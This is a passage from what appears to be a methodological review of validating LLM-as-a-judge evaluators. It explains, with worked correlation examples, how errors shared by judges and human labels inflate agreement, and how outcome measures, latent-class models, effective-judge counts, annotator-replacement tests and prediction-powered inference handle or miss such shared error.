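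The most relevant evidence would come from a random sample of the outputs that the evaluator will score. Researchers could pay for informed labels on that sample, using documents, expert help or later outcomes as the task allows. The sample needs to be fairly large, because most of the information comes from the labels that the extra facts reverse. If those facts reverse 14% of ordinary labels, 200 outputs will yield only about 28 reversals.

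For some qualities, such as whether a joke is funny, there may be no hidden fact to find, and ratings from new readers in the intended audience are the right criterion. But if the joke is part of a safety briefing, someone who knows the equipment still needs to check the instructions around it.

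## Using additional measures to separate validity from shared error

If an evaluator and a human label have an agreement of .60, researchers can't tell from that figure alone how much of the agreement comes from shared error. They can find out by adding other measures of the same outputs, if they know which measures have unrelated errors.

In the half-spurious case, the evaluator's true validity is .50 and the human label's is .60. Suppose researchers also obtain two outcome measures for every answer, such as a test run and a later report on whether the advice worked. Each correlates at .7 with the target quality, and neither shares errors with any other measure. The researchers don't know these validities. They see only the correlations:

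| | Evaluator | Human label | Outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | .60 | | |
| Outcome 1 | .35 | .42 | |
| Outcome 2 | .35 | .42 | .49 |

The evaluator and the outcomes have only the target quality in common, so each correlation among them is the product of two validities. Multiplying the evaluator's correlations with the two outcomes, and dividing by the correlation between the outcomes, cancels the outcomes' own validities:

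$$a^2 = \frac{r_{J1}\,r_{J2}}{r_{12}} = \frac{.35 \times .35}{.49} = .25$$

The evaluator's validity, a, is therefore .50. The same step for the human label gives .42 × .42 / .49 = .36, and the square root of that is a validity of .60. The target quality accounts for .50 × .60 = .30 of the agreement, and the other .30 is spurious.

The outcomes don't have to be accurate. If they correlated with the target quality at only .4, the observed correlations would be lower but the validity estimates would be the same. Weak outcomes require more data, however. If the outcomes correlate with the target quality at .7 and scores are normally distributed, 400 answers give a 95% interval of roughly .40 to .60 for the evaluator's validity. At .4, the same precision takes about four times as many answers.

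It matters more that the measures' errors are unrelated than that the measures are accurate, but researchers can only partly check whether the errors are unrelated. If the assumptions hold, the evaluator's correlation with outcome 1 times the human's correlation with outcome 2 should equal the evaluator's correlation with outcome 2 times the human's correlation with outcome 1. Suppose outcome 1 is a set of tests written by a language model that misreads questions in the same way as the evaluator, which raises the correlation between the evaluator and outcome 1 to .45. The two products are then .189 and .147, and the difference shows that the assumptions don't hold.

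A weakness common to both outcomes would not produce a mismatch. If the shared influence S also affected each outcome at .2, the products would still be equal, but the estimated validities would be .65 and .71, and the spurious part of the agreement would appear to be .14 instead of .30.

### With only one outcome measure

Psychologists often estimate validities from three measures, using the formula above with any two of them in place of the outcomes. A researcher who has the evaluator, the human label and one outcome would calculate

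$$a^2 = \frac{r_{JH}\,r_{J1}}{r_{H1}} = \frac{.60 \times .35}{.42} = .50$$

and conclude that the evaluator's validity is .71. This is wrong because the formula assumes that all three measures have unrelated errors. It also gives .85 for the human label and .49 for the outcome, whose true validity is .7. The evaluator and the human support each other's mistakes, so the one measure without those mistakes looks the least accurate. The three estimates reproduce the three correlations exactly, and nothing in the data contradicts them.

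A single outcome is still useful for comparing validities. The ratio of .35 to .42 equals the ratio of the evaluator's validity to the human's, whatever the validity of the outcome. Evaluators A, B and C from the earlier example, with true validities of .50, .40 and .70, would correlate with the outcome at .35, .28 and .49. C therefore ranks first by correlation with the outcome, although it ranked last by agreement with human labels.

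Sometimes the three-measure formula gives an impossible answer, which can be a sign of shared error. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared language models' questionnaire answers about their own behavior with human and LLM ratings of that behavior. For responsiveness, a broad factor covering how well a model adapts to and engages with users, the questionnaire scores correlated at .53 with the LLM ratings but only .18 with the human ratings. The LLM and human ratings correlated at .59. The formula therefore gives a validity of √(.53 × .59 / .18), or 1.32, for the LLM ratings, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

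The judges and the questionnaire answers may therefore share something that human ratings lack. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not remove the correlation between the judges and the questionnaire. If one quality produced all three correlations, the correlation between the questionnaire and human ratings should have been at least .32, the product of the other two. It was .14 lower, but the 95% interval for this difference includes zero, so with only 25 models, chance could also explain the result.

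### Estimating errors shared by judges and references

Outcomes with unrelated errors can be hard to find. Sunkavalli proposes an estimator that does not require any reference measure to be free of the judges' errors. The references, which Sunkavalli calls anchors, could be ordinary human labels and a set of expert scores. The model for judge j and anchor k is

$$J_j = t + c + e_j \qquad\qquad A_k = t + \lambda_k c + u_k$$

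where t is the quality of the answer, c is the error common to all the judges, and $\lambda_k$ is the extent to which anchor k shares that error. The remaining terms are unrelated random errors. The model requires every judge to respond equally strongly to quality, and every judge to respond equally strongly to the common error.

The estimator uses covariances, which are correlations before anyone has divided by the standard deviations. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and the common error a variance of .5, and that $\lambda$ is .6 for the human labels and .2 for the experts:

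| Covariance between | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges (K) | $\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_c^2$ | 1.50 |
| Judges and human labels ($M_1$) | $\sigma_t^2 + \lambda_1\sigma_c^2$ | 1.30 |
| Judges and expert scores ($M_2$) | $\sigma_t^2 + \lambda_2\sigma_c^2$ | 1.10 |
| Human labels and expert scores (P) | $\sigma_t^2 + \lambda_1\lambda_2\sigma_c^2$ | 1.06 |

A researcher who knows only the values in the last column can recover the variance of quality:

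$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{KP - M_1M_2}{K + P - M_1 - M_2} = \frac{1.59 - 1.43}{2.56 - 2.40} = 1$$

Subtracting 1 from K leaves .5 for the common error. Subtracting 1 from $M_1$ and $M_2$ leaves .3 and .1, which are 60% and 20% of the common error. The method needs at least two judges, because K is a covariance between judges. It also needs at least two anchors, because with one anchor there would be only two covariances for three unknowns.

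In simulations that followed the model, the estimator recovered the correlation between an anchor's errors and the judges' common error to within about .02. Sunkavalli compared the estimator with a method in which the researcher trusts one anchor completely. As the trusted anchor's own error correlation rose from 0 to .6, that method's estimate for the other anchor fell from the correct value of .50 to zero. A researcher who wrongly trusted human labels could therefore conclude that a badly contaminated reference shared no error with the judges.

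The formula is undefined when an anchor shares all of the judges' common error, because $M_k$ then equals K and the denominator is zero. Near that point, the estimates become very uncertain. The method is therefore least informative when human labels share all of the judges' errors, which is when those labels are most misleading and researchers most need the method.

Sunkavalli supplies three tests of the model:

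- With at least three judges, every pair should have about the same covariance.
- With at least three anchors, each pair of anchors should give the same variance for quality.
- Judges from the same model family should not covary more than judges from different families. If they do, calculating K only from pairs in different families removes the effect.

No real panel has yet passed the test of the judges' covariances. A panel of three people who rated 431 stories failed it, as did a panel of six LLM judges from six providers that scored 499 answers to mathematics and science questions. Sunkavalli constructed anchors for the LLM panel with error correlations of 0, .4 and .7. An analyst who ignored the failed test would have estimated these correlations at .89, .96 and 1.03.

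One reason was that the judges' dependence on correctness ranged from .32 to .87 instead of being equal. After Sunkavalli used the answer key to rescale the judges, the estimates were .02, .27 and .56, which is the right order. But the interval for the middle estimate ran from −.56 to .71, and the panel still failed the test. A researcher who had an answer key would also have little need for the estimator.

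Passing the tests would not prove the model correct. Suppose a prompt shared by all the judges adds .2 to the covariance between any two of them and does not affect the anchors. K becomes 1.70, and the formula now implies that the human labels share 40% of the judges' common error instead of 60%, although the labels have not changed. The tests can easily miss this, so Sunkavalli advises against using the estimator on any panel with a common prompt template, which many panels have.

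A bias that adds .2 to all four covariances would count as quality, and the only estimate to change would be the variance of quality, which would become 1.2. Sunkavalli calls this case harmless for estimating an anchor's contamination, but it is the most harmful case for judging whether the scores are valid.

The error correlation is also hard to estimate when the judges and the anchors all use rating scales such as 1 to 5. The same observed correlations can then be consistent with an error correlation of either .30 or .80, and adding more anchors of this kind doesn't help. The estimator needs at least three anchors with finely graded scores.

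### Several qualities, several methods

Measuring a second quality can also expose shared error. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Suppose the influence S in the running example is fluency, which has no relation to correctness. The judge and the human also rate clarity, and both of these ratings correlate with fluency at .8. There is one outcome measure for each quality. A test run correlates with correctness at .7, and a trial of whether readers can follow the instructions correlates with fluency at .7:

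| | Judge: correctness | Judge: clarity | Human: correctness | Human: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: clarity | .48 | | | |
| Human: correctness | .60 | .40 | | |
| Human: clarity | .48 | .64 | .40 | |
| Test run (correctness) | .35 | 0 | .42 | 0 |
| Reader trial (clarity) | .42 | .56 | .35 | .56 |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) applies Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix to ergonomic assessments and lists their rules for reading it. Measurements of the same trait by two different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by different methods. They should also correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method.

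The judge and the human satisfy both rules. They correlate at .60 on correctness and .64 on clarity, and the correlations between the two qualities are lower, at .40 to .48. Yet half of the .60 is spurious. The correlations between the qualities are a warning, because correctness and clarity are unrelated in this example, but a researcher who didn't know this might reasonably suppose that clear answers are correct more often.

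The judge's correctness score correlates at .35 with the test run and .42 with the reader trial, so it measures clarity better than correctness. The human's correctness rating correlates slightly more with the test run (.42) than with the reader trial (.35), as a measure of correctness should.

The matrix is therefore informative only if the methods have different errors. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used one to compare two personality questionnaires completed by language models. Both were self-reports, so a model's usual way of describing itself could raise the agreement between them. When Contreras compared a different questionnaire with human ratings of how models behaved, the average correlation across five traits was only .09.

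*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a similar matrix for language models, in which the methods include paraphrasing, translation and assigning the model a persona. Such a matrix would show how much a result depends on the prompt, but if applied to a judge, it would not reveal an error that the judge makes under every wording.

Asking about each quality separately can make the matrix easier to interpret. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score essays on several qualities. When a judge gave all its scores in one response, an overall impression of the essay affected every score. Requesting each score in a separate call cut this effect by half.

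### Yes-or-no measures

For verdicts such as "correct" and "incorrect", researchers can use a latent-class model, which treats the true answer as a hidden category and estimates each measure's error rates from how often each combination of verdicts occurs. The simplest version assumes conditional independence, which *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) describes as doubtful in many practical situations.

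Counting shows how many measures the model needs. With k measures there are $2^k$ combinations of verdicts, and one frequency follows from the others because they add up to 100%. The unknowns are two error rates per measure and the share of answers that are correct:

| Measures | Free frequencies | Unknowns | Frequencies left for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | none (too few to estimate) |
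| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 20 |

Egami and Shin (2026) point out in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that three measures are just enough to estimate the model, but not enough to check it.

Three measures can mislead badly, as the earlier case of 60 correct and 40 false answers shows. The rater and the judge both approved all the correct answers and the same 20 false ones. Suppose researchers add a test run that passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of false ones. The model fits the results perfectly, but it treats the 80 approved answers as the correct ones. It therefore estimates that the rater and the judge have no errors and that the test wrongly fails 30% of correct answers.

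A second test of the same quality, with unrelated errors, reveals the mistake. Each test passes 70% of the approved answers. If all those answers were correct, as in the model, 49% would pass both tests. In fact 61% do, because the approved group includes both correct and false answers. No version of the model with conditional independence can fit this result.

Researchers can then allow the judge and the human rater to share errors, which adds two unknowns, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. With three measures, the model would have nine unknowns and only seven frequencies to estimate them from. With four, it would have 11 unknowns and 15 frequencies, so a judge, a human rater and two independent checks are again enough, provided each check has some relation to correctness.

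Egami and Shin describe a more general approach, in which researchers sort their measures into at least three groups. The approach allows errors to overlap within a group but not between groups. GPT-4 and GPT-5 might form one group, two Claude models another and an open model a third. Egami and Shin also suggest treating people who can't see the other labels as a separate group, because human errors may differ from those of language models. Treating them as separate is risky when people and models read the same text and lack the same facts.

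Their own method also lets error rates depend on features of the text, so it allows for shared errors that come from a recorded feature such as length. It can't adjust for shared errors caused by a fact that the text leaves out. They tested the method on 1,412 online complaints about Chinese officials, using labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4 to estimate how an accusation of wrongdoing affected whether a complaint was reported to higher authorities. In repeated samples, their 95% intervals contained the result obtained from expert labels 86% of the time. Intervals calculated as if one model's labels were correct contained it 15 to 57% of the time. The shortfall from 95% to 86% may reflect errors that the three models shared.

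Four or more measures make it possible to check for conditional independence, but Egami and Shin caution that passing the check does not establish it. Two tests written from the same mistaken specification could agree because they share its error.

### Inferring shared bias from the judgments themselves

Two recent methods try to account for shared bias without an independent outcome. *JABER*, the quality-control procedure that tracks label errors and shared bias together, models the chance that an inspector approves a label as $1/(1+e^{-x})$. In one simple case, x is 1 for a correct label and −1 for an incorrect one, and a bias in favor of the label adds 2. An inspector with the bias then approves an incorrect label 73% of the time, as often as an inspector without it approves a correct one.

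Further approvals from inspectors with the same bias can't distinguish between these two explanations. An analyst who ignored the bias would assume that an incorrect label passes only 27% of the time. Each approval would then multiply the odds that the label is correct by 2.7, and five approvals would raise the analyst's confidence from 50% to over 99%.

JABER selects between accepting the label, requesting another inspection, obtaining a fresh label and sending the case to an arbitrator. In simulations where shared bias made repeated inspections unreliable, it lowered the combined cost of checking and errors by an average of 4.65% relative to tracking correctness and bias separately. It relies on estimates of how strongly each bias affects each kind of check, and an arbitrator with the same bias could still confirm a wrong label.

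*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses the correlations between many LLM judges' scores to find several hidden influences on those scores. It takes the strongest influence to be quality and the others to be biases. In scores for a set of peer reviews, one of the supposed biases correlated at .49 with review length.

Across 12 benchmarks, their method reduced error by up to 26.8%. That largest reduction was relative to majority voting on one dataset, where simple averaging also did better than voting and their method improved on averaging by about 9%. The benchmarks' reference labels are mostly human ratings and preferences, so the lower error could partly reflect closer agreement with human mistakes.

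The method's weak point is its assumption that the strongest influence is quality. The evaluator in the running example depends more on S (.6) than on the target quality (.5), so in a panel of such judges, the method would label S as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when the strongest influence may not be quality, but people in the example also respond to S.

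### Why more LLM judges add little

Using several LLM judges as the additional measures is cheap, but it can hide shared error. If a researcher replaces the two outcomes in the running example with two more judges just like the first, any two of these judges correlate at .25 + .36 = .61. The formula then gives a validity of √(.61 × .61 / .61), or .78, for the evaluator and .77 for the human label. The product of the two is .60, so none of the agreement appears spurious.

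The effective number of judges measures how much independent information a panel contains. If k judges make errors of equal size that correlate with one another at r, their average error varies as much as that of

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

independent judges. As k grows, this number approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited number of judges with r = .5 would be worth only two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference was the majority verdict of 100 people. The judges' errors correlated at .391 on average, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × .391), or 2.18, independent judges. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would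 have reached about 94% by majority vote.

Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02% under independence. Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem, since each of the three most highly correlated pairs combined models from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to .456.

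Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of .206 among ten judges (five open-weight models, each used with two prompts), which makes them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Three stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged 92% accuracy on a set of preference pairs, but their errors correlated at .56, so they were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

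These correlations depend on the reference labels, because when a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. If two judges each err on 5% of pairs, their errors are unrelated, and 3% of the labels are wrong, their measured errors will still correlate at about .33. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels at random barely affected the correlation among their ten open-weight judges, but those judges were right only 63% of the time on the subset used for comparison. Wrong labels could account for more of the correlation among accurate judges, who make few mistakes of their own.

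Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by mixing strong and weak judges. A panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges had an effective number of 3.83 judges, compared with 1.88 for the six frontier judges alone. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges. A panel can have a higher effective number and still be less accurate, because the effective number only describes how far the judges' errors cancel out.

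Counting every vote as separate evidence can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In one test, Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 preference pairs. In 28% of them, an analysis that treated the ten judges' votes as independent found a significant difference, while one that counted each pair once did not.

Better ways of combining the votes recover little of the lost information. The stable methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with correct labels available to set the weights. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the average of the judges' scores with a geometric median, which limits the damage from a few judges that fail badly. This works only while the failing judges are a minority, so it does not protect against a mistake that most of the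 panel shares.

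## Methods that treat human labels as the truth

Many researchers take human labels as the correct answers. They either test whether an LLM judge can replace the human labelers or use a few human labels to correct the judge's scores. They don't try to separate the judge's validity from errors it shares with the labelers.

### When human judgment is the standard

The best argument for this approach is that some questions have no answer apart from what people think. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) note in *ALTRA-TEST* that researchers can check whether code runs or a mathematical answer is correct, but that human judgment defines the correct label for something like response quality. If nearly everyone in the intended audience finds a story boring, no hidden fact could show that it is exciting. An automated judge is therefore valid if it predicts their reaction, whatever features of the story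 it relies on.

In the linear model, this argument changes the target from correctness to the raters' common opinion. Anything that influences all the raters is then part of the target, and the only error in a label is the individual rater's noise. With this target, the usual correction for noisy raters gives the right answer, although it increased the error when the target was correctness.

The argument fails when the label stands in for something else, such as accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, define a response as correct if human evaluators judge it correct, and one of their examples is the sum 4 + 7 = 11. But 4 + 7 equals 11 whatever the evaluators think. Human labels are reliable in this example because evaluators can check the sum themselves, but they are less reliable for claims that evaluators can't easily check, such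 as that a backup tool encrypts its files.

A label can also stand in for a considered preference. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, shoppers rated one chatbot more than a point lower after learning whether the product met their requirement than they had before. Both ratings are human judgments, so treating human judgment as the standard doesn't determine which rating an automated judge should match.

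One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether learning some fact would make raters withdraw a label. A reader who learns that a joke took a week to write will probably find it as funny as before. A rater who learns that the files are unencrypted will no longer approve the backup answer, so that approval was an estimate of something other than the rater's own reaction. A single helpfulness rating often mixes both kinds of judgment, because it covers tone as well as accuracy.

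### Which people set the standard

Even when human judgment is the right standard, people differ in their judgments. The judge that Narayanan tested agreed fairly well with SummEval's experts but hardly at all with its crowdworkers, although both groups' ratings were reliable. Both groups rated summaries from 16 systems, each of which had summarized the same 100 articles.

Using a stronger judge did not resolve the conflict. When Narayanan replaced a 0.5-billion-parameter judge with larger models from the same family, up to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from .13 to .55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between .02 and .05.

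To find out what each group was responding to, Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in ratings came from differences between systems and how much from differences between articles. The ranges cover four qualities, including coherence and fluency:

| Ratings by | Variation between systems | Variation between articles |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 32–45% | 13–18% |
| Experts | 18–34% | 5–23% |
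| Crowdworkers | about 1% | 11–16% |
| Expected by chance | about 1% | about 6% |

The crowdworkers consistently rated the summaries of some articles higher than those of others, but they did not distinguish between the systems. The experts did, which is a reason to prefer their ratings when comparing summarization systems. That doesn't prove the experts right, because a bias toward one system's style would also make their ratings differ between systems. Adjusting for length lowered the experts' average share only from 26.5% to 26.1%, so length doesn't explain the difference, but other cues might. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts had also revised their ratings after seeing one another's scores. Narayanan concludes only that the two groups are not interchangeable.

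Researchers can rarely make this comparison. Narayanan examined 13 datasets that could be used to validate judges and found that only SummEval supported it for individual items. If a dataset merges its raters' labels into one, researchers can't later tell whether two groups of raters disagreed.

### Items with several reasonable ratings

Two people can see an item in the same way and still label it differently. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a rater considers more than one label reasonable. A rater might think a sarcastic comment could fairly count as toxic or not toxic, but most rating forms allow only one answer. The choice then depends partly on how the rater resolves doubt.

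Suppose that 60 of 100 comments are clear and 40 are ambiguous, and that raters who must choose a label call 36 of the ambiguous ones "not toxic". Judge A interprets all 100 comments as the raters do but, as a precaution, calls every ambiguous one "toxic", so it agrees with them on the 60 clear comments and 4 of the ambiguous ones, or 64%. Judge B gets 15 of the clear comments wrong but calls every ambiguous one "not toxic", so it agrees with the raters on 45 + 36 comments, or 81%. A validation study would favor B, although much of its agreement comes from labeling ambiguous comments the way the raters usually do.

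Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking each rater for a response set, which is every label the rater considers reasonable. If judge B also recognizes which comments are ambiguous, A would match people's response sets on all 100 comments and B on 85. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

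Response sets remove the effect of forced choices but not of missing facts. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, defines the target as the labels that raters would consistently endorse when working carefully, and treats lapses of attention and forced choices as distortions of those labels. But a rater who doesn't know that the encryption claim is false will consistently endorse the backup answer even after reading it carefully, so the mistake becomes part of the target.

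Selecting items because human raters disagree on them can also make a judge look better than people, since it lowers the measured agreement among those raters. He and colleagues examined code summaries to which three raters had all given different scores for content adequacy. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating was .43 higher on Krippendorff's alpha than a human rater's agreement with the others. When they put a human rater in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed, that person also appeared to be ahead, by .48 for Java code and .39 for Python.

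### Tests for replacing a human annotator

Some researchers have developed tests that give a yes-or-no answer instead of an agreement figure. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items:

1. The people and the LLM label the same items.
2. Researchers set aside one person. For each item, they measure how well the LLM's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how well the absent person's label does.
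3. They calculate the share of items on which the LLM matches at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person matches at least as well as the LLM. Ties count in both shares.
4. They subtract a margin from the person's share, because human labels cost more, and test whether the LLM's share is significantly higher than the result. The usual margin is .10 for crowdworkers, .15 for skilled annotators and .20 for experts.
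5. They repeat this for every person and adjust for having run several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the LLM matches the others better than one crowdworker does on 20 of 100 items, worse on 15 and equally well on 65. The LLM then does at least as well as the crowdworker on a .85 share of the items. The crowdworker's share is .80, and the margin lowers it to .70. The difference of .15 is about 2.5 standard errors, so the LLM wins this comparison before the adjustment in step 5. When Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets and six LLMs, at least one LLM passed on nine of the datasets.

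Calderon and colleagues assume that researchers have no verified labels and approximate them with the annotators' collective responses. The test can therefore reject a perfect judge. In the earlier case of 60 correct and 40 false answers, three raters might all approve the correct answers and the same 20 false ones. A judge that makes the same 20 mistakes ties with every rater on every answer and passes, while a judge that makes no mistakes loses to every rater on those 20 answers. The perfect judge's share is .80 and each rater's is 1, so it fails even with the margin of .20.

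The AltRA-Test that Omar and colleagues propose can be used on most crowdsourced data because it does not require the same people to label every item. Researchers start with items that each have at least three human labels and one LLM label. They draw a random sample as large as the original set, with repeats allowed. For each sampled item, they choose three human labels at random to form a human panel, then replace one of the three with the LLM's label to form a mixed panel. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both kinds of panel across the whole sample.

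The LLM may lower alpha by a small margin, which with panels of three is

$$\varepsilon = 0.1 \times (1 - R_h)$$

where $R_h$ is the human panels' alpha. If that is .60, the margin is .04 and the mixed panels need an alpha above .56. Researchers repeat the whole procedure, 300 times in the paper's experiments, and the LLM passes if the mixed panels stay above the limit in about 95% of the repetitions.

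Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With standard prompts, the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and with the best prompt for each model they passed in 95. In 49 of the 71 passing cases, adding the LLM raised the panels' agreement. Omar and colleagues suggest that the LLM was a better choice in these cases than another person from the same pool. But an LLM would also raise agreement if it repeated the pool's common mistakes more consistently than any one person.

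The result also depends on which raters are in the pool. Omar and colleagues used a dataset of 123 people's ratings of conversational safety, and four LLMs passed when they drew panels from everyone. When they ran the test separately in 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters, but only narrowly, and with 13 tests some failures are likely by chance.

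Passing the test means little when people barely agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, an LLM that labeled at random never passed when human alpha was above .1, but passed 62 to 92% of the time when alpha was below .05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least .2.

### What the simulated shared bias leaves out

Omar and colleagues used simulations to check whether their test accepts accurate LLMs and rejects inaccurate ones. They simulated six people and an LLM labelling items whose correct labels were known, and made the LLM either more or less noisy than the people. With 200 items, the less noisy LLMs passed 98% of the time and the noisier ones about 1%.

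Omar and colleagues then gave the people and the LLM a common bias. The AltRA-Test still performed well, accepting 100% of the less noisy LLMs and 2% of the noisier ones. The alternative annotator test did about as well, accepting 98% and 1%. When only the people had the bias, the alternative annotator test wrongly accepted 18% of the noisier LLMs, while the AltRA-Test still accepted 2%. They conclude that shared errors affect the AltRA-Test less than the other tests.

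But this simulation includes only a mild kind of shared error. For each item, Omar and colleagues chose one wrong label in advance. Annotators erred independently of each other. When one erred, they gave the chosen wrong label half the time and a random label otherwise. The annotators therefore shared a tendency to pick the same wrong label, but they did not tend to make mistakes on the same items. With 30% noise and four equally common labels, two annotators would both give the chosen wrong label on only about 3.5% of items. Even at the highest noise level in the simulation, each annotator was more likely to give the true label than the chosen wrong one.

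The backup answer is a different case because the missing fact misleads nearly everyone who reads it. The simulated bias also has little relevance to yes-or-no verdicts, which have only one possible wrong label.

A calculation shows what can happen when people share mistakes on the same items. Suppose again that 60 of 100 answers are correct, and that people tend to approve those and the same 20 false ones. Each person also departs from this pattern at random on 10% of answers. One judge has the same 20 false beliefs but departs from the pattern on only 5% of answers, while another judge is always right:

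| | Accuracy | Alpha of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 74% | .53 |
| Two people and the judge that shares their mistakes | 77% (judge) | .59 |
| Two people and the perfect judge | 100% (judge) | .45 |

The margin is .047, so a judge needs an alpha of about .49 to pass. With enough answers, the judge that shares people's mistakes will pass and the perfect judge will fail. Omar and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the test cannot detect errors the LLM shares with the annotators.

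They also checked the test on real data with known answers. CIFAR-10H contains many people's labels for small photographs in ten categories, and the original dataset supplies a reference label for each photograph. The average person was right 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues compared the test's result with accuracy for 45 combinations of LLM and prompt:

| | At least as accurate as people | Less accurate than people |
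|---|---|---|
| Passed | 8 | 0 |
| Failed | 1 | 36 |

The test result matched accuracy in 44 of the 45 cases. The cases are not independent, because they come from ten models with four or five prompts each, but the result is still good evidence that the test works when people are usually right. It provides little evidence about shared error, which could rarely occur because the raters could see the object they were naming and were wrong only 6% of the time. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where people judged long passages and programs under time pressure, error rates ranged from 31% to 59%.

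### Correcting many scores with a few labels

Other methods use human labels to correct an LLM judge instead of deciding whether to trust it. Suppose a developer has the judge's verdicts on 10,000 outputs and human labels for another 200. The verdicts may be biased, and the labels alone give an imprecise estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. For an average, such as the share of approved outputs, the estimate is

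$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)$$

where $f(x)$ is the judge's verdict and $y$ is the human label, each counted as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. As *PERRY* (2025) explains, the predictions on the large set make the estimate more precise, and the labeled data correct its bias. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that reduces the influence of poor predictions, so that they don't make the estimate less precise than the labels alone would.

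The Rogan–Gladen correction dates from 1978 and comes from epidemiology, where researchers used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, it follows from counting the judge's approvals. If a share θ of outputs is good, the judge approves

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

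of all outputs. Here sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge approves, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. Solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Researchers estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a small sample. Lee and colleagues use these estimates to correct results from LLM judges and state that they treat human evaluation as the ground truth.

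Suppose that 60% of a system's outputs are correct. People approve all of those and a quarter of the false ones, while the judge approves 72% of all outputs:

| Type of output | Number | People approve | Judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| False but convincing to people | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| False, and people notice | 30 | 0 | 9 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **72** |

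The judge approves 63 of the 70 outputs that humans labeled good and rejects 21 of the 30 they labeled bad, so its sensitivity appears to be .90 and its specificity .70. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (.72 + .70 − 1)/(.90 + .70 − 1) = .42/.60, or 70%. Prediction-powered inference also gives 70%, from .72 + (.70 − .72). Both methods lower the estimate from 72% to 70%, although only 60% of the outputs are correct.

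Both methods correctly estimate how many outputs people would approve, so 70% is the right answer if the developer wants to know that. But the judge's specificity in detecting false outputs is only 22/40, or .55, because it approves nine of the ten that also fool people. With that figure, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give (.72 + .55 − 1)/(.90 + .55 − 1) = .27/.45, or 60%.

More data only narrows the interval around the wrong value. With 10,000 judged outputs, the approximate 95% intervals are:

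| Human labels | Prediction-powered inference | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59–81% | 54–86% |
| 200 | 64–76% | 62–78% |
| 2,000 | 68–72% | 67–73% |

With 50 labels, both intervals include the true 60%, but only because they are wide. The larger studies give narrower intervals, which exclude it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their intervals are valid without assuming anything about the model that makes the predictions. This guarantee covers every error the judge makes relative to the labels, but not errors in the labels.

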